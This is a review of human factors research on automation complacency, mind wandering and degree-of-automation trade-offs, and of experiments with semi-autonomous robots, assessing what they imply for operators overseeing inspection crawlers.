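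An operator who follows the 60-second schedule exactly has only a one-in-three chance of seeing the probe lift off for 20 seconds and settle again. An experimenter who counted missed failures would record two misses in three and might call the operator complacent, even though the operator was checking as often as was worthwhile. If that miss rate is unacceptable, the company has to change the job, for example by adding an alarm or giving the operator less to do.

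*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a more detailed cost model for a flight simulation in which one task is automated. In that model, unlike the simple one above, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. The modellers then applied it to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, which would count as complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas it should have become less efficient if growing trust in the machine had made them careless. They may instead have been learning how to share their attention among the tasks.

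Gouraud and colleagues cite several experiments in which people looked at the original readings less often when automation was working than when they did the task by hand. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task than operators who caught them.

That second comparison is more informative. It is reasonable to look less at a task when a machine is doing it, so a drop from manual levels does not show that people looked too little. A difference in looking between operators who caught the errors and those who missed them at least links looking to catching errors. Even so, the operators who missed errors might have been following a reasonable schedule and been unlucky.

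Operators can look in the right place and still become complacent. Merritt and colleagues mention two failed attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. An inspection company might therefore gain little by moving the contact display to a more prominent position if the operator's mind is on other work.

People may also differ in how much they are inclined to monitor. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 online workers how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations with a heavy workload. The answers were moderately correlated with attitudes towards monitoring (|r| = 0.42), but not significantly with attitudes towards using automation to lighten one's workload. Because the survey covered only imagined behaviour, a company could not safely use such a questionnaire to choose its operators.

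### Mind wandering

An operator's attention can also drift to something unrelated to the job, which psychologists call mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies estimating that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time mind wandering. It is more common when tasks are easy, long or monotonous, as much monitoring is.

The most relevant experiment in their review is by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler. Pilots in a simulator flew the approach to an airport, following beacons at altitudes that a controller gave them. At set moments, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not need to interact with the system. The automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things instead.

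This weakens the common argument that a self-steering inspection robot frees the technician to concentrate on the data. That may happen if the data arrive steadily and need a response. If the crawler spends 20 minutes crossing featureless steel, the technician may spend part of that time thinking about something unrelated.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that mind wandering and complacency are linked, since both take attention away from the task. They leave open whether trusting the machine leads operators to let their minds wander, or mind wandering leads them to rely on the machine more. They also describe a theory in which lapses in attention lead to further lapses. An operator who has missed a few details understands the situation less well, finds the display less meaningful, and so pays it even less attention.

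Much of the evidence for these ideas comes from reading and simple reaction tasks. People whose minds wander while reading understand less of the text. Something similar probably happens with an ultrasonic trace, but that is an inference. Asking people about their thoughts also interrupts them, which may briefly restore the attention the experimenter is trying to measure.

Monitoring automation can also be demanding and stressful. In a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation, people detected fewer hazards as time passed, and fewer when monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier driving studies disagree about workload. Some found it was close to that of driving by hand, while others found that automation moved it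 away from a suitable level.

### What happens as the machine does more

The 1993 experiment varied how reliable the automation was but not how much it did. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation to test the "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). With more automation, people and machines should perform better together while everything works, but worse when the automation fails.

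The experiments covered tasks as different as air traffic control and running a simulated process plant, and one used a simulated teleoperated robot. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by result, for example from worst to best performance. Conditions whose results did not differ by a statistically significant amount received the same rank.

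For each experiment the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how well two rankings agree. To calculate it, one takes every pair of conditions and counts how many the two rankings put in the same order and how many in the opposite order:

τ = (same order − opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied in the first ranking × pairs not tied in the second)

Suppose an experiment has low, medium and high automation, and people perform significantly better with high automation than with low or medium, which tie. Of the three pairs of levels, two are in the same order for automation and performance, and one is tied on performance. Tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.82. Finally, tau was averaged across the experiments that had measured the same thing.

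| What the experimenters measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after return to manual | 9 | −0.34 |

The averages follow the predicted pattern, but the individual experiments vary a lot. Reported workload fell with more automation in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Situation awareness fell in five, did not change in four and improved in two. Performance after a return to manual control got worse in five of nine experiments. The benefit to routine performance is much better established than any of the drawbacks.

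One weakness of the method is that any significant difference in an experiment with only two conditions gives a tau of +1 or −1, however small the difference is. Delays of half a second and half a minute would count the same. The averages therefore give some indication of how consistently an effect appears, but very little of how large it is.

Onnasch and her colleagues thought the most important boundary lay between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses what to do. They separately analysed six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary. In these experiments, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers advised designers concerned about return-to-manual performance to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

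For inspection, the boundary would lie between software that marks an echo and software that decides whether a weld needs repair. The finding would favour having the robot flag defects for a person to confirm over having the robot decide and the person handle exceptions. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both, so even a large average effect is weak evidence for a design rule.

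In the meta-analysis, neither the number of tasks nor the participants' expertise seemed to affect the strength of the trade-off. This seems to conflict with the 1993 result, in which the number of tasks mattered a great deal. But only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used a single task and only three used experts, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

### The nuclear control room dispute

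The lack of experts was one reason two human factors researchers, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, doubted that the lumberjack effect applied to complex workplaces. They had argued earlier that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, not only in degree. On that view, researchers cannot predict how a control room crew will behave by extrapolating from what students do with a few gauges.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system that helped them test the plant's pressure relief system. They worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. In some runs a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

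The crews handled these failures about equally well whatever the degree of automation, and their situation awareness improved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed the use of professional crews but raised five objections.

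Their main objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or makes a mistake, whereas in the simulator a valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A good support system should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so it would be odd if more support made them worse at it. Similarly, if a crawler's tether snags while its flaw-detection software is working properly, how well the operator frees the tether is little evidence of whether the operator would notice if the software stopped marking cracks.

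Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to judge how important various plant readings were at a given moment. They argued that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant, because an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

The study also did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect predicts a gain in routine performance and a loss during failures, and the simulator data covered only failures. A finding that automation does no harm during failures would be important to a designer even without evidence of a gain at other times. The more serious objection is that the failures were not failures of the automation.

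The number of crews is a more serious problem. Wickens and colleagues counted eight in each of the experiment's counterbalanced conditions. If eight crews each work with both low and high automation, a difference must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A moderate loss could therefore have gone undetected. A Bayesian analysis would better show how strongly the result counts against the effect, because it compares how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a difference.

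Operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions addressed the disputed point directly. Both positions are reasonable, since professionals may sense a problem that a small experiment cannot detect, or they may repeat what their training has taught them about automation.

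Wickens and colleagues agreed that the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included little evidence from real operators in complex settings, and said it was an open question whether the effect applies there. The simulator results are a good reason for an inspection company not to assume that professionals will behave like students, but they do not show that professionals are safe from the problem.

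### The 2025 return-to-manual experiment

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) made the automation itself fail and asked whether an operator's state just before a failure predicts how well they will respond. If it does, a company could in principle act before anything goes wrong.

The participants were 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia, and half worked with each of the two degrees of automation. They ran a simulated air traffic sector with about eight aircraft on the screen at a time. They accepted aircraft entering the sector, handed them off as they left, and prevented conflicts. Two aircraft were in conflict if they would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Participants prevented a conflict by selecting both aircraft, which made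 one of them climb.

After practising without automation, each participant completed three 30-minute scenarios with it. The scenarios contained 30 conflicts in total and 18 near misses, in which two aircraft came close but stayed far enough apart. The automation handled 24 of the conflicts correctly and failed on the other six.

The lower-degree automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant had to judge whether they would conflict. Many of the highlights were false alarms because they included the near misses. The higher-degree automation resolved conflicts itself by changing an aircraft's altitude, then added a line to a log. The first arrangement resembles software that flags defects for a person to confirm, and the second resembles a robot that decides and leaves the exceptions to a person.

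When the automation failed, participants in both groups prevented about the same share of the conflicts, but those with the higher-degree automation took 12.1 seconds longer. They also trusted the automation more. Those with the lower-degree automation more often reported conflicts between aircraft that were in no danger. Differences in workload and engagement went in the expected direction but were too small to be conclusive, and fatigue was about equal.

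The extra delay only partly supports the lumberjack effect, because the proportion of failures that people caught did not differ significantly. Twelve seconds could matter a great deal when two aircraft are converging, but a crawler moving at 5 cm a second would cover only 60 cm in that time, and the operator could send it back.

#### Predicting the response from the operator's state

The simulation paused every three minutes, and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The failures came about three minutes after some of these pauses. For each failure, the researchers averaged the participant's two most recent ratings.

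They then separated differences between people from changes within one person. Suppose a participant's workload ratings average 5 over the whole experiment, while the average for all participants is 4. This person scores +1 on the comparison between people. If their ratings before a particular failure were 6 and 8, the average of 7 is 2 points above their own overall average, so they score +2 on the comparison within the person.

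If differences between people predicted performance, a company might select or train operators differently, but if changes within a person did, it would make more sense to watch for times when an operator is likely to perform poorly. About 63% of the variation in whether participants resolved a failure, and 85% in how quickly, was within people. Some of this within-person variation must come from the failures themselves, since some conflicts are harder to spot than others.

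| One-point increase | Effect on resolving a conflict the automation missed |
|---|---|
| Workload, compared with the person's own average | 1.75 times less likely |
| Fatigue, compared with the person's own average | 1.40 times less likely |
| Fatigue, compared with other people | 1.13 times less likely |
| Trust, compared with the person's own average | 1.36 times more likely |

These figures, which combine both groups, come from a logistic model, so they describe changes in odds. Someone who would normally resolve 80% of such conflicts has odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 1.75 gives about 2.3 to 1, or a 70% chance. None of the ratings predicted how quickly people responded when the groups were combined, and engagement predicted neither outcome.

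Fatigue and workload had the effects most people would expect. People did worse when they felt busier than usual, even with the higher-degree automation. This fits the 1993 finding that other work draws attention away from the automated task better than it fits a common explanation for the lumberjack effect, that automation leaves people with too little to do.

The result for trust is harder to explain. Participants missed fewer conflicts when their trust rose, although they should have missed more if trust made people careless. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust rose as participants learned to predict what the automation would do. Participants may also have reported more trust when they felt in control of the task, in which case trust was a sign of good performance rather than a cause of it.

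The researchers also analysed each group separately. With the lower-degree automation, a one-point rise above a person's usual workload made them 2.02 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict, and 5.76 seconds slower when they did. With the higher-degree automation, the same rise made them 1.51 times less likely to resolve one and had no significant effect on speed. However, a model that allowed the effects to differ between the groups fitted the data no better than one that did not, so the experiment gives no good evidence that workload matters more when the automation does less.

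#### An earlier experiment with different results

Part of the study repeated an experiment that the same researchers had published in 2022, with 102 people using the same higher-degree automation. In the 2022 experiment, people responded more slowly when their trust rose above its usual level. Among those with high trust to begin with, each extra point of trust added 9.79 seconds. Among those with low fatigue, each extra point of fatigue cut response time by 5.24 seconds. Workload had no effect. The 2025 study did not reproduce any of these results.

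Participants in the later experiment reported more fatigue and a higher workload, perhaps because they had first spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft. That might explain why the fatigue benefit seen among fresh participants did not appear again. It does not explain the trust result very well. People's accuracy and speed after failures were similar in the two experiments.

Chance is another possible explanation. The combined analysis tested three effects (between people, within people and the two in combination) for each pairing of four ratings with two outcomes, making 24 tests. If none of the effects were real, about one would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The 2025 experiment found four significant effects, which suggests that some are real but doesn't show which. The two experiments have opposite implications for a company that adjusts its automation whenever an operator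 reports high trust.

### How far the results apply to inspection

The 1993 experiment most closely matches inspection work in which an operator watches a robot while doing something else. An operator who reads one crawler's data while another scans, for example, has competing tasks, a machine that usually works, and failures that need a fairly quick response. A company therefore has good reason to test whether operators still notice a lost probe contact when they have a second crawler to manage.

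The air traffic experiment is a poorer match for judging inspection data. The screen showed each aircraft's position and altitude, so a participant who looked at the right pair could work out the answer. But a faint crack beside a weld may remain ambiguous however carefully the technician looks. A technician could therefore miss it through lack of skill or because the signal is poor, without any lapse of attention.

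Failures are also much more common in the laboratory. Participants in the 2025 experiment met six in 90 minutes. In the earlier example of 10,000 weld sections, the software missed two flaws. A technician who reviewed 500 sections a day would come across one of these misses about every ten working days, assuming the technician recognised it. A researcher would have to follow the technician for about 60 working days to observe six. Short experiments with frequent failures may therefore overestimate how much people check a machine that almost never seems to be wrong.

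Feedback widens this difference. When a participant in the air traffic simulation missed a conflict, an alarm sounded and the aircraft turned yellow. By the end of the session, everyone had learned that the automation was fallible and roughly how often it failed. A technician who accepts a scan in which the software missed a crack gets no such signal, so the scan looks like another success and gives the technician one more reason to trust the software.

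## Experiments with operators of semi-autonomous robots

Experiments with real and simulated robots resemble inspection work more than most of the flight and air traffic simulations do. They mainly test what happens when a robot takes over its own movement, which usually lowers the operator's workload and often improves navigation. Few test whether the operator then inspects better or catches more of the robot's errors.

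### A colonoscope steered by magnets

In a standard colonoscopy, a physician pushes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon. This stretches the tissue, which can be painful, and the technique takes a long time to learn. Engineers and physicians in Leeds, Nashville and Turin have been developing an endoscope that a magnet pulls from the front instead. A robotic arm holds one magnet outside the patient's abdomen, and a second magnet is in the endoscope's tip, with the camera. When the arm moves its magnet, the tip follows and pulls a tether behind it.

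*Enabling the future of colonoscopy with intelligent and autonomous magnetic manipulation* (Martin, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2020) compared three layers of control, each building on the one before.

In direct robot operation, the user moves the arm with a joystick, but the tip may not follow. The force between the magnets depends on their distance and angle in a complicated way, so the same joystick push can have different effects at different moments. The camera image can also be tilted, and the user has to correct for this mentally.

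The next layer, which Martin and colleagues call intelligent endoscope teleoperation, lets the user steer the tip using its video, without attending to the arm. Sensors in the tip help the computer estimate the tip's position to within about 5 mm and its angle to within about 6°. The computer uses these estimates to calculate where the arm should move. The user still chooses the direction continuously, so "assisted steering" is a simpler name.

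In semi-autonomous navigation, the software also chooses the direction. It searches the image for the lumen, the open channel through the colon, which usually appears as a large dark area. It turns the tip until the lumen is in the centre of the image and then moves it forward. The tip slows down when the lumen is off-centre, which helps keep it from hitting the colon wall.

The operator can override the software by clicking elsewhere in the image to set a new direction, or by steering with the joystick. The software can recognise when it has lost the lumen, because a close-up of the colon wall contains few distinct edges. The arm then moves its magnet away, the operator pulls back slightly on the tether, and the tip realigns with the lumen. Martin and colleagues do not describe a similar check for cases where the image has plenty of edges but the software has chosen the wrong dark area.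 The operator would have to notice that error.

### Ten novices and a latex colon

Ten people with no experience of endoscopy tried all three modes in a latex model of the colon. A cover hid the model, so they had to rely on the screen. They had 20 minutes to get used to each mode and then made five attempts with it, which gave 50 attempts per mode. To complete an attempt, they had to reach the far end of the colon, 100 cm away, within 20 minutes. They filled in the NASA-TLX after each attempt.

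| | Direct robot operation | Assisted steering | Semi-autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts completed | 29 of 50 (58%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Average time, completed attempts | 11 min 8 s | 4 min 6 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Effort | 81 | 27 | 18 |
| Mental demand | 79 | 29 | 18 |
| Frustration | 74 | 24 | 17 |
| Temporal demand | 68 | 34 | 22 |
| Physical demand | 57 | 23 | 15 |
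| Performance (high means failure) | 54 | 18 | 15 |
| Mean workload | 71 | 25 | 17 |

Mean workload fell by 54 points between direct operation and semi-autonomous navigation, and assisted steering accounted for 46 of those points (85%). Letting the software choose the direction removed the other 8 points and saved no time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for assisted steering than for letting the software choose the direction.

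All participants used the modes in the same order, from direct operation to semi-autonomous navigation. They had made ten attempts in the same latex colon before they reached the last mode, so practice may explain part of the gain. It could easily account for the 8-point difference between the last two modes.

Practice is less likely to explain the whole of the earlier drop. Martin and colleagues cite another study with the same model colon, in which novices using a conventional endoscope took 17 minutes on average at first and 11 minutes after 11 hours of training. If people learn the magnetic endoscope at a similar rate, which is uncertain because it works differently, a few attempts would not cut the time from 11 minutes to 4. In a separate study, *Magnetic flexible endoscope for colonoscopy*, the developers examined how quickly five novices learned to use the device (Mamunes, Campisano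 and Martin, 2021).

The 50 attempts per mode also came from only ten people, who made five attempts each. Martin and colleagues' significance tests for completion times used every completed attempt, although attempts by the same person are not independent observations.

In the semi-autonomous attempts, the software was in control 91% of the time on average. Users still overrode it in 38 of the 50 attempts, most often in the rectum, where several sharp turns put the lumen out of the camera's view. They also fed in the tether by hand. These operators had little opportunity to become complacent, because the robot often needed help and its difficulties were easy to see. A version that needed help in only one of 50 attempts would lower workload further, but the earlier experiments with reliable automation suggest that its operators might respond worse when it needed help.

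The trial measured navigation and did not test whether participants could find lesions. They had to reach the end of the colon as fast as possible. The trial also covered only the insertion of the endoscope, but physicians do most of their searching for polyps while withdrawing it.

The University of Leeds' *Using robotic assistance to make colonoscopy kinder and easier* quotes James Martin as saying that the robot takes over the steering, "leaving the operator to think about the clinical task". This is plausible, since a person who is struggling with a joystick has less attention for the image. But the low workload scores show only that steering became easier, not what the participants did with the attention they saved.

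### The pig trial and later development

Two other tests were done in anaesthetised pigs, whose colons are more winding than human colons. One operator worked on each pig, and neither had used an endoscope before. Mean workload was 60 with a standard endoscope, 60 with direct robot operation, 18 with assisted steering and 19 with semi-autonomous navigation.

Although assisted steering and semi-autonomous navigation nearly tied, the effort score fell from 19 to 10 with semi-autonomous navigation, while frustration rose from 18 to 28 and time pressure from 17 to 28. The operators may have found it annoying to wait while the robot worked through a difficult bend. Semi-autonomous navigation was also slower than assisted steering, by about 50 seconds in one animal and a minute in the other. With only two operators, these differences at most hint that handing over more of the steering can have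 drawbacks for the user.

The software was in control 87% of the time in one pig and 78% in the other. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that the semi-autonomous mode, with its built-in limits, was acceptably safe. However, a veterinary surgeon checked the safety of the procedure throughout, so the trial cannot show how well a novice would oversee the robot alone.

The project has since moved towards clinical use. Pietro Valdastri, who leads the Leeds laboratory, co-founded the company Atlas Endoscopy in 2021 (Diagnostics World News, 2025). Clendening (2023), in *VISE affiliated researchers conduct phase 1 trial of novel magnetic endoscope*, reports that the first phase 1 trial in people has started at Vanderbilt University. The Leeds laboratory has also worked on a magnetic robot that rolls.

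Ingenia's *Perfecting pain-free colonoscopies* describes a plan for disposable endoscopes with controls simple enough for staff with a nursing qualification to do much of the procedure. This could make colonoscopy available to more patients. It could also split the work, with one person supervising the robot's movement and another judging the images. Easier steering would then not free the attention of the person looking for lesions.

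### Switching between manual control and autonomy

The colonoscope's operators could interrupt the robot, but the trial did not test whether this option helped. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) at the University of Birmingham tested this directly in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*. They had people drive a simulated wheeled robot with variable autonomy through a maze and back. Of 24 participants, 23 produced usable data.

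Each person used three modes: driving with a joystick, sending the robot to places by clicking on a map, and switching freely between the two by pressing a button. The researchers varied the order of the modes, which reduces the practice problem that the colonoscope trial had. Everyone had to complete a training course without collisions before starting.

One area of the maze made the task harder for the robot, and another made it harder for the operator. In the first, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings, which interfered with its navigation. In the second, the operator had to say whether the two objects on each of ten cards were identical or mirror images. The researchers told operators to give the cards priority over driving.

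| | Joystick | Autonomy | Free to switch | Effect of mode (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the route | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s | 0.61 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| NASA-TLX | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 0.34 |
| Time to finish a set of cards | 41.7 s | 39.5 s | 39.3 s | No significant difference between modes |

An η² of 0.34 means that the control mode is associated with about a third of the variation that remains after setting aside consistent differences between people.

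People who could switch between manual control and autonomy finished fastest and had about as few collisions as with autonomy alone. Their workload was higher than with autonomy but lower than with manual control. Chiou and colleagues suggest that deciding when to switch takes some mental effort. Participants described switching as more stressful and demanding but also more fun, and many preferred it. A company that chose the mode with the lowest workload would have picked autonomy, which was the slowest.

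The card task gives some evidence on whether autonomy frees the operator for other work. Participants were only about 2 seconds faster at it with autonomy than with the joystick, and they made about as many errors. They took 33.2 seconds in a separate test without any robot, so looking after a self-driving robot seems to have slowed them by about 6 seconds.

Autonomy may still have helped while participants did the cards. Because they gave the cards priority in every mode, using the joystick harmed their driving more than their work on the cards, and most of the joystick collisions happened while they were doing the cards. Similarly, a technician who puts the inspection data first may read them about as well when steering a crawler by hand as when using autonomy, but steer the crawler worse. Autonomy would then protect the crawler more than it improved the inspection.

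*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) measured situation awareness, which Chiou and colleagues did not, and compared switches initiated by the person with switches initiated by the robot. The operators navigated a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. When the robot initiated the switches, the work was more efficient and the operators' workload was lower, but their situation awareness was worse than when they initiated the switches themselves.

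The awareness scores were the operators' own ratings, so they don't measure how much the operators would have noticed. The trade-off still makes sense, since people who have to decide when to take over have a reason to keep watching. A crawler designed to request help when it loses track of a weld gives them less reason to watch, which is a problem because it won't always detect that it has lost track.

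Poor situation awareness can also lead people to use autonomy more, as Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) found in two sets of experiments reported in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*. Performance also fell when awareness was poor, even when the automation was working reliably. Operators may leave a crawler in autonomous mode because the camera view is too poor for them to steer by hand, which would also make it hard for them to notice a mistake. Their company might misread this as a sign that they trust the crawler and that all is well.

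### What a person adds when conditions get worse

An experiment with a construction robot gives a clearer idea of when it is worth keeping a person involved. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot that drills holes, places brackets and fastens screws on a mock building façade. Ten novices used it in two modes, half starting with each. In teleoperation, they controlled the arms through a virtual reality headset. In the semi-autonomous mode, they selected the target and brought the tool close to it, and the robot did the precise alignment and drilling. The researchers also ran the robot without an operator.

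Chen and colleagues measured workload only for drilling, where the average fell from 61.7 with teleoperation to 32.9 with semi-autonomous control. That difference is almost four times the typical spread between participants, but the comparison is with teleoperating two arms through a headset, which is already difficult. They reported the averages and their spread but no significance tests.

The robot succeeded in 53% of drilling trials with teleoperation, 82% with semi-autonomous control and 96% with automatic control. The ranking of the three modes changed when something blocked the camera's view.

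| Share of the target or view blocked | Semi-autonomous success | Automatic success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| 25% | 81% | 91% |
| 50% | 77% | 56% |
| 75% | 73% | 33% |

Suppose a site has some clear targets and some that are 75% blocked, and *p* is the share that are blocked. The success rate, in percent, is then 82 − 9*p* with an operator and 96 − 63*p* without one. The two rates are equal when *p* = 14 ÷ 54, or about 0.26, so the operator would improve the overall rate only if the blocked share were higher than that. The best arrangement would be to involve the operator only for the blocked targets, but someone or something would have to recognise which targets are blocked.

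The operators in this experiment took part in every trial. They chose each target and could correct the robot or try again, rather than watching it work alone and stepping in when it failed. The results support keeping people in the work when conditions are poor, but they do not show that a person who only monitors the automatic mode would correct its failures.

### Whether operators notice more when the robot drives

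One experiment came close to testing whether autonomy helps people inspect. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues asked 20 people to check a home through a telepresence robot, a video screen and camera on wheels. In the harder of two tasks, the participants had to see whether the front door was closed, a tap was running, or anything on the floor could cause a fall.

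Participants did the task once with assisted driving, in which the robot only slowed down near obstacles, and once with autonomous navigation. In the autonomous condition they could switch to manual driving, and nine people did during the harder task. Some switched because they were not sure what the robot was doing, and others because they wanted to move it for a better view.

Nine of the 20 participants noticed an object on the floor that could cause a fall when using autonomous navigation, and 8 of 20 did when using assisted driving. More than half missed the hazard in each mode, even though looking for hazards was part of their task.

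The experiment was too small for a difference of one person to show either that autonomy helped or that it made no difference. A rough calculation that treats the two conditions as separate groups gives a range for the effect of autonomy from 26 percentage points worse to 36 points better. With one hazard per person, an experiment would need roughly 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60%. Giving each person many hazards to find would be more practical.

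The effect on workload depended on the task. In the easier task, which was to find a resident, talk to them and drive back, average frustration was 2.00 out of 5 with assisted driving and 1.47 with autonomy. In the harder task, it was 1.75 with assisted driving and 2.32 with autonomy. The harder task required people to stop, turn and look closely at things, as inspection does. Inspectors may therefore find a robot annoying to use when they want to look behind a door, even if it is good at reaching the room.

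People's ratings of their own attention changed in a similar way. They felt they were attending to more aspects of the situation with assisted driving during the easier task, but with autonomy during the harder one. The higher ratings with autonomy in the harder task may not indicate better oversight, because they did not come with a clear improvement in finding the hazard.

### Noticing that the robot is wrong

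Missing a robot's mistake is a different problem from missing an object on the floor. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, with 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, with a planned failure in each system. Participants could intervene once per system, by giving the robot a new destination.

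Novices intervened earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot time to free itself. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing (partial η² = 0.10), compared with 31% for differences between the tunnels.

Intervening early did not necessarily help the robot. The researchers continued the simulation after each intervention to measure how much of the tunnel system the robot would explore. It did not explore significantly more after a novice's intervention than it would have alone, but it did explore more after help from intermediate or experienced participants. The analysis treated each person's four interventions as independent, so the differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

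Operators' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and the intermediate group only 4.17. A supervisor who assigned difficult inspections to the most confident operators could therefore end up giving them to novices.

One of the four tunnel systems is especially relevant to inspection. Late in the mission, the robot reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. It kept moving normally, whereas in the other three systems it got stuck, which anyone watching could see. Only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake, and on average the robot explored less with human intervention than it would have alone.

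A crawler would make the same kind of mistake if it scanned one strip twice and skipped the next. Its motors, camera and probe could all be working, so the operator would have to compare its path with the plan to see the problem. Most participants said they would prefer a robot that asked for help, but a robot cannot do that if it has not detected that it took the wrong tunnel.

Better displays might help people respond to problems the equipment can detect. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people to search a mock disaster site with a robot and analysed data from 14. In one of two trials, the screen showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and noise in the robot's laser readings, and a warning sounded when a score rose.

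With these scores, participants reported a lower workload (r = 0.724), were quicker to switch control when the situation changed (r = 0.570), and had more trust in their own awareness (r = 0.577). An r above 0.5 is usually considered a large effect in this type of analysis. The number of victims they found did not rise significantly (r = 0.436).

These results are weaker than the effect sizes suggest. Ruan and colleagues made 12 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and the smallest was 0.007, for workload. The site's layout also differed between the trials with and without the scores. Six participants thought the layout used without the scores was harder, and three thought the other was. The experiment did not test what participants knew about the situation, and people can trust their own awareness more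 without being right.

In *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000), David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley compared levels of automation for a simulated telerobot that handles nuclear materials, and included failures of the automation. Theirs is the only one of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that used a teleoperated robot, so the averages from that analysis are only indirect evidence about robot operators.

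### What the experiments measured

The table shows what these experiments can contribute to a judgement about oversight.

| Experiment | Workload | Situation awareness | Detection of robot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic colonoscope | Yes | No | No, although the researchers recorded overrides |
| Telerobot for nuclear materials | Yes | Yes | Included automation failures |
| Maze robot with free switching | Yes | No | No |
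| Office robot with switching by person or robot | Yes | Operators' own ratings | No |
| Construction robot | Yes, for drilling | No | No |
| Telepresence robot in a home | Yes | Operators' own ratings, and whether they noticed a hazard | No |
| Tunnel robot with planned failures | No | No | Partly, through the timing and quality of interventions |
| Search robot with extra displays | Yes | Trust in their own awareness | Partly, through the time taken to switch control |

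Workload is the best-covered outcome, probably because a questionnaire is easy to administer and fits any task. There is good evidence that people find robots easier to use when they don't have to control every movement. However, the largest reductions in workload were in the colonoscope and construction experiments, where the controls used for comparison were very hard to use. A company whose crawler is already easy to steer should expect a smaller benefit from letting it drive itself.

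A lower workload alone does not show that autonomy frees the operator to inspect. The operator also has to turn the spare attention to the inspection data and find more flaws as a result. The experiments give little support for either step. People did the card task about equally well whether they or the robot drove, and about as many noticed the hazard on the floor in both modes. Another reason for doubt is that some pilots' minds wandered when automation gave them spare time.

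These results don't disprove the claim. Neither experiment used trained inspectors, who may make better use of extra time. Operators close to overload, such as those steering around a tight bend with a poor camera image, could also benefit more than people driving a robot through an ordinary home.

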